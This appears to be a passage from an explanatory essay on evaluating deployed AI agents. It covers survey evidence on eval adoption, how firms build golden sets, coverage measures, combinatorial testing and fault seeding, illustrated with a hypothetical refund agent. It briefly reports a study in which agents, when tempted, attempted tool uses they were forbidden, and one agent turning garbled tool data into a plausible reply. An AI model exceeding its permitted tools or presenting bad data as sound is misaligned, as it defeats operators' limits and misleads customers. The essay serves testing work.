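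If a shop's staff still answer refund emails by hand, a shadow test could compare the agent's decision on each email with that of a person who knows the policy, which monitoring usually can't do. The agent would need read-only access to the order records and would have to draft refunds without issuing them. Customers would see only the staff's replies, so the shop wouldn't learn how customers respond to the agent's questions or whether they understand its explanations. It could learn this from a limited rollout, with the conditions for stopping agreed in advance.

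## How many deployed AI systems have automated evals, and why not all?

Replay and shadow tests build on the evals a team already has, and many teams have few or none. There is no reliable count of how many deployed AI systems have automated evals. The closest evidence comes from two research papers, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and from surveys by companies that sell testing tools or services. These surveys include LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* and one by the testing firm QualiZeal and HFS Research, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026).

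| Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, interviews | 20 teams with agents in production or pilots, 2025 | 5 had a benchmark set |
| Pan and colleagues, survey | 31 people who build such agents, 2025 | 74% used human checks, 52% LLM judges, 42% rules |
| Lu and colleagues | 27 AI companies linked to a start-up accelerator, winter 2025–26 | 3 had test sets with automated pipelines |
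| LangChain | 1,340 professionals, late 2025 | 52.4% ran offline evals, 37.3% online evals |
| Deccan Chronicle | 101 US quality and technology leaders, 2026 | 15% had a purpose-built approach to AI testing |

The share with some form of automated testing ranges from 11% to 52%, partly because the surveys asked different questions. Running a few offline evals is much easier than having a "purpose-built approach". LangChain also asked about whole organisations, so a company that tests only one of its ten agents counts as running evals. The share of systems with evals is therefore probably lower than the share of organisations that run them.

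### What the surveys measured

Pan and colleagues define a benchmark set as curated tasks with expected outputs, which is close to a golden set. The 15 teams without one relied on A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring, but they may still have had some automated grading. In some of the 20 cases, an LLM judge scored its confidence in each live response, and the team sent low-confidence responses to experts along with a random sample of the rest.

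The paper's summary says that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". But survey respondents could choose several methods, so their answers don't show which one they primarily relied on. The question was also optional, and only 31 of the 86 people with deployed systems answered it. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

Human checking often means that a person approves each output before anyone acts on it. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports, for example, that chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos at DBS Bank, while people remain responsible for the final analysis. Such approval protects the customer, but staff can't rerun it when the model changes, so unless someone has saved the verdicts as test cases, they start with no evidence of how well the new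 version works.

The 11% in Lu and colleagues' survey probably understates how many companies have automated evals. The survey question offered a five-level scale, from no criteria to a closed loop of A/B testing. Three companies chose automated test sets, but six chose A/B testing, the top level, and may well have automated tests too. Seven companies (25.9%) had no explicit criteria, and nine relied on a few "golden samples" that someone inspected by hand. Eight of the 27 were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot, stages at which missing evals are less surprising.

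Lu and colleagues also asked whether companies were confident that a new model or prompt was better than the old one. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence, two had none and seven had high confidence. The answers measure only confidence, which a company can have even if its tests are bad.

LangChain's results suggest that many organisations record what their agents do without grading it. About 89% of respondents had some way to observe their agents' behaviour, while 52.4% ran offline evals. Among respondents with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation at all. Many organisations without evals therefore probably have traces they could use to build a golden set.

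### Who answers, and who asks

None of these samples is random. Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, events about agents and social media, and they warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Lu and colleagues invited 50 companies and 27 replied. People who attend events about agents probably test more than most, so the real share of systems with evals may be lower than their answers suggest.

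Vendors that sell testing also get good publicity when their surveys find that few companies test properly. Wells's *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026*, a marketing employee's account of a survey by the eval vendor Galileo, opens by warning of recalls and lawsuits. But a vendor's sample can also inflate the share of companies that run evals. LangChain sells tools for tracing and evals, and its own users, who are more likely than most to run evals, may have been more likely to respond to its survey. In its sample, 63% worked in technology and 49% in companies with fewer than 100 people, so the results are weak evidence about hospitals or large retailers.

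In a July 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat, half of 157 enterprises said they had shipped an agent that passed its internal evals and then failed a customer (*The agent evaluation gap*, 2026). Only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, and 17% had no dedicated eval tool. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations tested before release reported at least one such failure in the past year (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*).

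The 61% is not the rate at which releases fail. If a company releases 50 changes a year, and each has a 2% chance of passing the evals and then failing a customer, the company has a 64% chance of at least one such failure that year.

Changes between the two VentureBeat surveys are also hard to interpret. Use of OpenAI's eval tools appeared to rise from 31% to 59% in a month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so much of the rise probably comes from differences between the groups of self-selected readers who answered each survey. The August sample had 140 people. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review and 21% chose automated evals, which suggests that many companies don't expect automation to replace their reviewers soon.

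### How some organisations built theirs

Anthropic's guide describes two customers that started using evals at different times. One of them, Descript, defined success for its video-editing agent as not breaking anything, doing what the user asked, and doing it well. People graded the results at first. Descript later switched to LLM judges, which use criteria from the product team and are periodically checked against human grades. It now runs separate suites for measuring quality and catching regressions.

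Bolt added evals to its app-building agent after many people were already using the agent. In three months it built a system that analyses the agent's code, uses other agents to test the apps in a browser, and has LLM judges check whether the agent followed instructions. Anthropic says evals get harder to build the longer a team waits, because staff have to work out the success criteria from a live system, but Bolt's experience shows that starting late is still feasible. Neither account gives the number of failures the evals caught.

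The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) has published more detail about how it evaluates GOV.UK Chat, which uses official guidance to answer questions. The chatbot is now part of the government's app, as Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports. GDS's evaluation software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, tests one component at a time by comparing actual output with expected output, so staff can check whether a wrong answer came from the search step or the writing step.

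GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how staff test changes against approved answers, using LLM judges to assess answer quality and standard search measures to assess retrieval. Experts also read conversation logs, and government AI specialists try to make the system fail. In the pilots, people reviewed more than 1,000 question-answer pairs by hand, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. Reviewing 1,000 pairs at three minutes each would take about 50 hours.

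GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. GDS attributes the gain to better models as well as its own work, so the evals can't explain all of it. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and many of the answers that failed were partly right.

Evals for an internal tool can be much smaller. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) describes a chatbot for staff in one department. A team of economists who knew the work wrote 60 test questions with approved answers, which is about as many as Anthropic recommends for a first set.

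### From a business requirement to a test

Writing 60 questions is easy only if someone can say what the system is for. Lu and colleagues worked with seven companies to turn vague business needs into 94 automated tests, in four stages:

1. **Choose partners.** They looked for companies with real professional tasks, experts willing to help define success, and data they could share.
2. **Find out what the task is.** Over about a month, with at least weekly meetings, each company demonstrated its work. The two sides chose a part that could stand alone as a test, and experts supplied or checked the right answer.
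3. **Package the task.** Each test has a description as vague as the original request, a settings file, the input documents and a grading program, sometimes with a reference answer.
4. **Try it and revise.** The researchers ran AI agents on the tests and reviewed the results with the company, typically revising three or four times.

The second stage is the most useful. A company that runs clinical-trial software first said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a structured data format. The meetings revealed that the agent also had to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to form fields and check the constraints. A test written from the first description would have passed a well-formatted file with the wrong visit dates. Similarly, a manager at the refund shop who asks for an agent that "refunds damaged goods" may not think to mention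 that staff check more carefully when a customer reports a fourth broken kettle.

Past decisions can supply the correct answers for an eval. In one test, an agent chooses six of 24 job applicants, and the grader compares its choices with the company's real interview list. Experts don't have to invent an answer, but the test measures agreement with the recruiters, so an agent loses points for choosing a good candidate they overlooked.

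The resulting tests were hard enough to separate systems. The best of 14 combinations of model and agent program scored 64.41 out of 100, and the same model scored 53.45 in a different program. Lu and colleagues say that any organisation can adopt their method in minimal time. A month per company is quick for outsiders learning a new business, but an organisation with 40 AI uses would need more than three years if it covered one a month. Its own staff should be faster, since they already know the work. The partner companies were also unusually favourable cases, because the researchers picked ones with experts and data to offer.

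### Why some systems have none

Anthropic says some teams put off evals because they think they need hundreds of cases. A guide can correct this misunderstanding, but other obstacles are harder to remove.

An organisation can't test AI uses it doesn't know about, and engineers no longer build all of them. For example, a marketing employee who adds a chatbot to a shop's returns page may never tell the people who run the shop's evals. In Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, an investor's survey of more than 1,000 engineers, 17% of respondents said that people who aren't developers regularly ship full customer-facing features. The respondents work mostly at the forefront of AI, so the figure is probably lower elsewhere.

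Even a known system may have no one responsible for its quality. In QualiZeal's survey, 37% of enterprises running AI in production had no named function accountable for it, Deccan Chronicle reports. In 19 of the 27 companies that Lu and colleagues studied, developers did the testing as a side task. A dedicated evals team like Anthropic's would help, but *Stop shipping AI features* points out that such a team needs a budget, a place in the organisation chart and new staff.

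Coding agents are easy to evaluate because their code either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't, but some work has no quick test of success. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. Pogorelec's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports on a survey in which 56% of IT professionals said they couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output.

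Experts can supply the missing answers, but they have to fit this around their other work. Two of the 20 teams needed months to collect and label their data because no public data existed. Collecting and labeling take longer when the data is confidential because fewer people are allowed to read the traces. In the survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

Suppliers that adapt an agent for each client have to repeat much of this work. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gives each client different tools and local dialogue. No single test set fits them all, so the team relies on A/B tests and client feedback instead. Clients could still share part of a test set. If the refund shop's supplier served 50 shops, all of them would want the identity check before the refund, even if their time limits differed.

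### Is an automated eval worth it for every use?

Husain and Shankar don't think every problem needs an automated eval. They advise teams to fix the prompt first, and to weigh the effort each automated check takes against the harm it would prevent. If an agent's answers are too long because nobody asked for short ones, adding a line to the prompt takes less work than building an eval. Simple code checks are usually worth the effort. An LLM judge is worth it only for a problem that persists and that the team will work on repeatedly, according to hamel.dev.

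Suppose the shop also has an internal tool that summarises meetings for its buyers. The shop's staff are considering one judge to detect unclear summaries and another to detect unclear refund explanations. Each judge needs 100 labels, which take 5 hours at three minutes each, and perhaps an hour of upkeep a week.

| | Meeting summaries | Refund explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a month | 200 | 50,000 |
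| Unclear | 5%, or 10 | 1%, or 500 |
| Staff time lost on each | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Staff time lost in a year | 10 hours | 500 hours |
| Cost of a judge in its first year | 57 hours | 57 hours |

The judge would cost almost six times as much as it could save on the summaries. For the refunds, it would pay for itself if it helped the shop prevent about 12% of the unclear explanations. The table leaves out customers' time and the value of being able to switch models quickly. Anthropic says teams without evals face weeks of testing when a better model comes out, while teams with them can upgrade in days. That benefit is again larger for the refund agent, because a bad upgrade would affect far more people.

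This method's weakness is that someone has to know the numbers in the table. Suppose the buyers start sending the summaries to suppliers as a record of agreed prices. One wrong price could now cost the shop thousands of dollars, but nobody has redone the calculation because everyone still thinks the tool is low-stakes. A rule that every AI use must have an eval would at least require someone to look at the tool.

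However, staff can satisfy such a rule with five easy meetings that the tool always summarises well. The shop could then report the tool as covered, although none of the five tests checks a price. This token eval may be worse than none if it convinces managers that they needn't look further. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate AI products, found that 13 of them used automated tests on integrated systems, and that practitioners often considered such tests "bordering on useless". But the study doesn't show that mandates cause weak tests, and none of the surveys above compares companies with and without a mandate.

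The shop could instead require a person to read some real output from every AI use. For a minimal setup, hamel.dev suggests that one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. With 40 AI uses, one round would take the shop 20 hours. Even if the expert found no failures in 50 outputs, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, which is far too high for refunds but probably acceptable for meeting notes. The expert can also learn how people use the tool by asking where the output goes. The shop should repeat the review on a fixed schedule too, because the buyers' new habit changed the risk even though the tool stayed the same.

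## What can coverage be a percentage of?

A shop that runs at least one eval on each of its 40 AI uses can truthfully report 100% coverage. The same evals might include cases for only 60% of the rules in its refund policy, and for 8% of the ways that customer, language and problem can combine. Coverage is a fraction,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed items that at least one test exercises}}{\text{all listed items}},$$

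so the percentage means nothing until someone names the list. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, define it in this way and set the result to 100% when the list is empty. By that convention, a team that has never looked for failure modes has covered all of them.

The refund agent could reach 100% on any of these seven lists and still fail badly:

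| List | What 100% means | Serious failure that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases | Every AI use has an eval | The refund agent's only eval checks its greeting, and it pays strangers |
| Written requirements | Every rule in the refund policy has a test case | The policy doesn't mention gift cards, and Omar's $20 goes to his debit card |
| Kinds of input | Every type of request has a case | The agent handles Spanish messages and guest customers, but skips the identity check for guests who write in Spanish |
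| Traffic | An LLM judge grades every live conversation | The judge passes a polite conversation that ends in an improper refund |
| Known failure modes | Every failure found so far has a case | The agent gives one customer's address to another for the first time |
| Components and configurations | The tests call every tool on every type of server | The agent calls the refund tool with the wrong amount |
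| Time since the last run | Every eval ran in the past day | The supplier updated the model an hour after the run |

### What programmers learned about code coverage

Coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where it usually means the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Suppose one line of the shop's code sets every refund to the order total. A test with a one-item order runs that line and passes, because the total equals the item's price. The line counts as covered, but it still refunds Dana the $77 order total for a $42 kettle.

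*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) measured how well coverage predicts whether tests find faults. The researchers drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. The suites came in fixed sizes (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), with 1,000 of each size per program. A tool made thousands of faulty copies of each program, each with one small change such as a reversed condition. The researchers then counted how many of the faulty copies each suite detected.

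Without controlling for size, test suites with more coverage detected more faults. Kendall's τ between coverage and the share of all faults detected was about 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. But larger suites run more code and find more faults. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. In one program it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero, and in another from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches or combinations of conditions instead of lines, predicted fault detection no better.

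Teams normally raise coverage by adding tests, so the correlation between coverage and effectiveness still has some value to them, even when it doesn't control for suite size. But a high percentage is poor evidence of a good suite. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find untested code and advise against making it a target.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), a replication, complicates this result. In the study, 11 language models wrote more than 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code, each of which had a faulty and a repaired version. When the models worked from the repaired code, some kinds of coverage helped predict which model's tests would catch later bugs, even among suites of equal size. When they worked from the faulty code, coverage did not reliably predict whether the tests would expose the fault.

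The shop could make a similar mistake by having a model write test cases from the current agent's behaviour. Those cases could cover every type of request and still record Omar's $60 card refund as the right answer. Having an expert approve each case protects against this, but no coverage figure measures that approval.

Low coverage is as much of a warning for an agent as for any other program, because a test can't reveal a fault in something it never exercises. Code coverage can be a percentage of a program's lines, which a tool can count, but nobody can list everything a customer might write to an agent. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a set of tests is sufficient, and that teams rely on project-specific judgments, such as grouping similar queries or sampling the paths an agent takes.

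### Use cases and written requirements

Counting use cases is the simplest option, and it suits a manager who wants to know which systems nobody tests. But it gives every system equal weight. If the shop has evals for 39 of its 40 AI uses, its coverage is 97.5%, whether the untested one is the buyers' meeting summaries or the refund agent that handles 50,000 conversations a month.

Written requirements make a more detailed list. If the refund policy contains 25 rules and the golden set has a case for 20 of them, coverage is 80%, and staff know which five rules still need a case. But one case per rule is a low standard. Dana's nine-day-old kettle tests the thirty-day limit, but an agent that ignored the limit would also pass her case, so the shop also needs a case where a customer asks for a refund on day 31.

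*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) offers some evidence that counting requirements is useful. It proposes an equivalent of code coverage for the written task descriptions from which language models generate programs. Tests guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than tests guided by code coverage. That result concerns generated programs, whose descriptions contain most of what they should do. A support agent also has to meet expectations that nobody wrote down, such as not insulting customers who ask for a refund too late.

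### Kinds of input and share of traffic

A list of input types can include situations that the policy omits, but someone has to think of the types. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for doing this called CheckList, which uses a grid of tests with a row for each ability the system needs and a column for each of three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the result stays the same. A directional test changes something that should matter and checks that the result moves in the expected direction.

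For the refund agent, part of the grid might look like this:

| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right item | Cracked kettle: refund $42 | Misspell "kettle": same refund | Raise the kettle's price by $10: refund rises by $10 |
| Apply the time limit | Delivered nine days ago: refund | Change the customer's name: same decision | Move delivery to ninety days ago: refusal |
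| Understand negation | "I don't want a refund, just a new kettle": no refund | Write "do not" for "don't": same decision | Add "Actually, I'd rather have the money": refund |

CheckList is meant for any language task, and Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on three: labelling a text's sentiment as positive or negative, spotting duplicate questions, and answering questions about a passage. The team behind one commercial sentiment model found new bugs with it, although they had already tested the model extensively. In another study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as practitioners without it.

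The grid is more useful for suggesting tests than as something to score. One sentiment model failed 2.6% of negation tests such as "The food is not poor", but 30.2% of those with a phrase in the middle, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Both kinds belong in the same cell, so a team that had written only the first kind would have filled the cell and missed the weakness. Invariance tests need no approved answer, so the shop can run them on raw logs, but an agent that refunds $77 with and without the typo will pass even if $77 is the wrong amount.

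The percentage also depends on how finely the team divides its inputs. If the shop sorts requests into five types and has cases for all five, its coverage is 100%. If it sorts the same requests into 50 types and the same cases fall into 20 of them, its coverage is 40%, although neither the agent nor the golden set has changed.

Some researchers try to avoid hand-drawn categories by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Ma and colleagues propose measuring how much of the range of possible prompts the test prompts cover, alongside a more conventional count of task types, styles and levels of complexity. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025) compares the embeddings of test questions with those of the documents a system searches to find documents with no similar test question, which can reveal a neglected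 topic. This method is less likely to distinguish a message about a kettle that arrived nine days ago from one about a kettle that arrived ninety days ago, because the messages mean nearly the same thing but need different answers. The framework also helps teams find and remove irrelevant documents, which can be sensible but raises coverage without adding a test.

Traffic coverage weights each type of request by how often it occurs. Staff can label a random sample of live conversations and count how many belong to a type with a test case. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for this sampling. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks didn't match the mix of requests on one company's internal AI platform, which serves many teams. Requests that gave the model tools made up 12% of traffic, so the company built its own test from them. It filtered out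 ambiguous cases so that code could grade the rest reliably, which reduced coverage of requests with free-text answers. A test set built from real traffic may therefore lack the requests that are hardest to grade.

Coverage weighted by traffic barely reflects rare requests. Suppose orders from hotels are 1% of the shop's conversations but 20% of the money it refunds. A golden set with no hotel orders could still cover 99% of traffic. Replaying a random sample of conversations, as in deployment simulation, has the same bias towards common requests. For a refund agent, it is useful to also report the share of refunded money covered.

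### Combinations of inputs

A system can handle every kind of input separately but fail when two or three occur together. Suppose the shop distinguishes 5 intents, 4 customer types, 3 languages and 4 account states, which make 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. Testing each one three times takes 720 runs for every change to the agent.

Pairwise testing needs fewer cases because it only requires every pair of values to appear together in at least one case. Each intent has to occur with each language, each language with each account state, and so on. The shop needs at least 20 cases, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of an intent and a customer type, and one case can contain only one of them. Twenty well-chosen cases are also enough, because each one covers six pairs.

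Those 20 cases can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined. The four dimensions produce 248 possible triples, and each case contains four of them, so 20 cases cover at most 80 triples, or 32%. If the agent skips the identity check only when a guest reports a missing parcel in Spanish, the shop could test every pair without triggering the fault. Covering every triple would take at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 cases.

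How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger a typical fault. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) reports that in a NASA database application, 67% of failures were triggered by a single value, 93% by at most two values together, and 98% by at most three. In a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, pairwise tests detected only 53% of 41 versions with deliberate faults, while tests of all five-way combinations detected every one. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes from such studies that covering all four-way to six-way combinations can provide very strong assurance. The shop has only four dimensions, so meeting that standard would mean testing its agent on all 240 cases.

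These studies examined conventional software. The closest test on language models is *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which studied models that answer questions about images. It combined 20 ways of degrading an image with 20 ways of garbling a question, giving 400 combinations per question. Two Qwen models answered some questions correctly in their original form and after each of the 40 changes alone. They got 26 to 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination. About 90% of the failures recurred on repeat runs, so chance explains little of the result.

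Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test. Pairwise sets found 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions, while sets that began with the combinations that had caused other models the most trouble found about 80%. If the shop can run only 20 cases, its record of past failures may be a better guide to choosing them than pairwise coverage.

Even testing all 240 combinations covers only the four dimensions that someone chose. Payment method isn't one of them, so if every test customer pays with a single card, the system can get a perfect score and still mishandle Omar's refund.

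### Tools, documents and configurations

Components are easier to count than inputs, because the organization built or bought them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh list four things to cover in a multi-agent system: the agents, the tools each may use, the tools each may not use, and the handoffs between agents. Their main example is an airline's customer service system, in which one agent directs customers to two others that answer questions and change seats. It has 13 items to cover: 3 agents, 2 permitted uses of tools, 4 forbidden ones, and 4 handoffs.

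The forbidden uses need the most care. If the agent that directs customers never changes a seat during the tests, that may only be because no customer asked it to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore wrote requests that tempted agents to use forbidden tools. Across ten systems, mostly demonstrations and research projects, agents attempted 23 of 248 forbidden uses. The shop could similarly test an agent that should only answer questions by asking it to send a refund.

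Full coverage of this list doesn't establish that the answers are right, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge. In one experiment, they made the airline's tools return garbled data. The agent sometimes turned this into a plausible reply, and the test passed because the agent had called the right tool without crashing.

For a system that searches documents, coverage can be a percentage of the stored passages. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) proposes measuring the share of passages that the system retrieves at least once during the tests. In the paper's example, a financial assistant correctly answers a question about revenue growth from three retrieved passages, and the answer gets a perfect score for being faithful to its sources. But if every test question retrieves the same three passages out of 100, the tests have covered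 3% of the collection.

In experiments with medical and financial documents, choosing questions that reached new passages exposed distinct retrieval faults earlier than choosing questions at random, improving a standard measure of early fault detection by 10 to 25%. This is better evidence than most proposed coverage measures have. But coverage counts wrong passages as well as right ones, so it goes up even if the refund agent retrieves last year's policy by mistake. Kim and colleagues also note that 100% coverage isn't always desirable, since some passages are boilerplate or irrelevant to the system's job.

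Bhardwaj combines several of these ideas and reports separate figures for tools, decision paths, states, boundary conditions and models. This is sensible because an average could hide a zero in one of them. Configurations such as server types and app versions belong on their own list. The routing fault in Claude's servers affected only requests that reached the wrong type of server, so tests on the right type would have missed it, however many tools they called.

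### When the evals last ran

Test results apply to the version of the system that was tested. If the shop changed its agent's prompt this morning, yesterday's tests ran on a different agent. The best way to judge whether results are current is therefore to check whether the tests have run since the last change. Running them on a regular schedule as well can catch changes that a supplier makes without notice.

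The date of the last run can mislead, because some checks in that run may not have produced results. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate for software that looks for problems in sensor data. The gate reported a pass in 48 seconds, although neither of the two checks for false alarms had run, and only six of the eight checks in another group had. A database wasn't ready, so the missing checks had produced errors instead of results. The gate counted violations among the checks that had produced results, found none, and passed. This went on for about two weeks.

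Jeon fixed this by comparing the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and by failing the release when the gate's result was inconclusive. The next run failed immediately. The system wasn't a language-model application, but the same fault could easily occur in one, because an eval that calls an LLM judge can time out. If 40 of the shop's 200 cases time out and the other 160 pass, a dashboard that counts only completed cases will show a 100% pass rate.

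### Failure modes nobody has seen

A case for every known failure mode is a good standard for a regression suite because it protects against old faults returning. How much it protects against new ones depends on how often failures repeat. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on long analyses of biological data, found 12 recurring failure modes that together covered 42% of failed attempts. Most of the others were one-offs. A test set with a case for each of the 12 would cover all the recurring modes but fewer than half of the failures.

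No method can list the failure modes that are missing, but there is a way to estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose the refunds manager reads 100 random traces, each with at most one failure mode, and six modes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trace shows a new mode is

$$\frac{\text{modes seen exactly once}}{\text{traces read}} = \frac{6}{100} = 6\%.$$

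We can see why by treating each of the 100 traces in turn as the next one. Six of them show a failure that none of the other 99 show, so in those cases the manager would have recorded something new. In the shop's traffic, 6% is about 3,000 conversations a month with failures that aren't on the list.

Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). Ecologists use the same statistics to estimate how many species they haven't yet found. *STADS* (2018) brought them to software testing by treating each new behaviour of a program as a species.

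The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The traces are random and independent.** A sample of complaints or unusually long conversations would give the wrong answer, as would ten traces from one customer.
- **The next trace comes from the same traffic and the same agent.** A new prompt or product line can bring failures that the old traces couldn't contain.
- **The manager notices every failure and sorts them consistently.** If a mode that appeared twice is really two modes, the number seen once rises from six to eight, and the estimate to 8%.
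- **Each trace shows at most one mode.** *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that one input can belong to several species. In that case, 6% estimates the average number of new modes in the next trace, and the chance of seeing at least one may be lower.

Noting only the first failure in each trace satisfies the last assumption, but it leaves out any mode that occurs only after another failure.

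A hundred traces also give only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that the estimate is within about 52 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence, which for the shop means anywhere from 0 to 58%. The real error is probably much smaller, because the guarantee covers every possible distribution of failures, but the count of six could still easily have been three or ten. If no mode had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which the shop shouldn't believe because of the rule of three.

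Nor does the estimate take account of harm. The next new failure could be a clumsy greeting or a refund to a thief.

### Breaking the system on purpose

All the measures so far count what the tests exercise, while fault seeding measures whether the tests detect faults. The team deliberately introduces faults into a copy of the system, runs the evals, and counts how many of the faults they detect. Inozemtseva and Holmes used this method to judge their test suites. Programmers call it mutation testing when a tool makes the changes automatically.

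Bhardwaj proposes four places to introduce faults in an agent, which the shop could use like this:

- **Prompt:** delete the thirty-day limit.
- **Tools:** make the refund tool return only the order total, as it did for Omar.
- **Model:** substitute a smaller one.
- **Context:** drop the first messages of a long conversation.

Staff introduce one fault at a time into the agent and run the golden set with the usual graders, number of attempts and pass mark. They also run the set on the agent without any introduced faults, because a suite that fails everything would appear to detect every fault. If the evals detect 16 of 20 faults, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%.

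This gives information that coverage can't. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* reports on ten widely used open-source agents, for which Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the ordinary code that handles a model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and runs the tool. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of its lines and detected 34% of the seeded faults. Four of the agents show how loosely the two figures are related:

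| Agent | Lines the tests ran | Seeded faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands | 54.9% | 41.7% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 70.9% |

The first three have almost the same coverage, but OpenClaw's tests detected about 50% more faults than Aider's. Kimi Code's tests ran nearly all the lines but missed 29% of the faults. These tests check the code around the model, so they don't show how well the agents' quality evals work.

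Some seeded faults are harmless. Deleting a sentence from the prompt may change nothing if another sentence contains the same rule. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any change the developers' full test suite couldn't detect was harmless, which removed up to 35% of the changes in one program. That was reasonable for comparing parts of a suite with the whole. But if the shop excluded every fault that its whole golden set missed, the set's detection rate would always be 100%, so someone has to check whether each undetected fault changes what the agent does.

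The seeded faults also have to resemble real ones. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that improved the detection of seeded faults more than any of its four rivals did. On 250 real bugs from these agents, its tests detected 43, and the best rival's tests detected two. The shop should therefore take as many seeded faults as it can from past incidents. Those faults will still resemble failures the shop already knows about, so the detection rate for new kinds of failure is probably lower.

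### How the layers multiply

For an eval to catch a failure, the test set has to represent that type of conversation, some check has to look for that kind of failure, and the check has to work. Suppose the shop's golden set represents 85% of traffic, 70% of failures are of a kind that some check looks for, and the checks detect 80% of those. If the three are independent, the evals catch

$$0.85 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.476,$$

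or about 48% of failures. Out of 1,000 failures, 850 occur in types of conversation that the set represents. Of these, 595 are of a kind that is checked, and the evals catch 476. A dashboard with the three figures side by side would look much better than this, and their average is 78%.

Evals can miss many failures even when one of the multiplied figures is 100%. If the shop extended its golden set to represent 100% of traffic, the evals would still catch only 56% of failures.

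Assuming independence tends to overstate coverage, because the conversations missing from a golden set are often the unusual ones that are hardest for agents. If the agent fails three times as often in the unrepresented 15% of traffic, only 65% of failures occur in the represented part, and the evals catch about 37% of all failures. The shop can avoid the assumption by taking a random sample of failures from live traffic. It would measure what share of them occur in represented types of conversation, what share of those a check is meant to detect, and what share of that last group the checks actually detect. Failures that the LLM judge misses lower the third share. The product of the three shares is correct for that sample even if the layers are related, but it leaves out any failures that reviewers didn't notice.

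## What should a claim of full coverage require?

A company that says its evals fully cover its AI systems could mean literally that an eval will catch every failure before it reaches a customer. Tests could never support that claim for the refund agent. The company could instead mean a bounded claim, which lists the systems the evals cover and the failures they check for, and states how many of those failures they probably miss. Tests could support a bounded claim that an outsider can check.

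### Why tests can't support the literal claim

The argument has three premises:

1. Tests can show that no failure is possible only if they include every situation the system can meet, or if success in the tested situations guarantees success in all the others.
2. No finite set of tests includes every situation that an open-ended system can meet.
3. Success in the tested situations doesn't guarantee success in the others.

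If all three are true, no finite set of tests can support the literal claim for an open-ended system.

The second premise follows mostly from arithmetic. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, a customer could write 10<sup>60</sup> twenty-word messages. Nearly all of them would be gibberish, but even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, there would still be 10<sup>36</sup> sensible messages.

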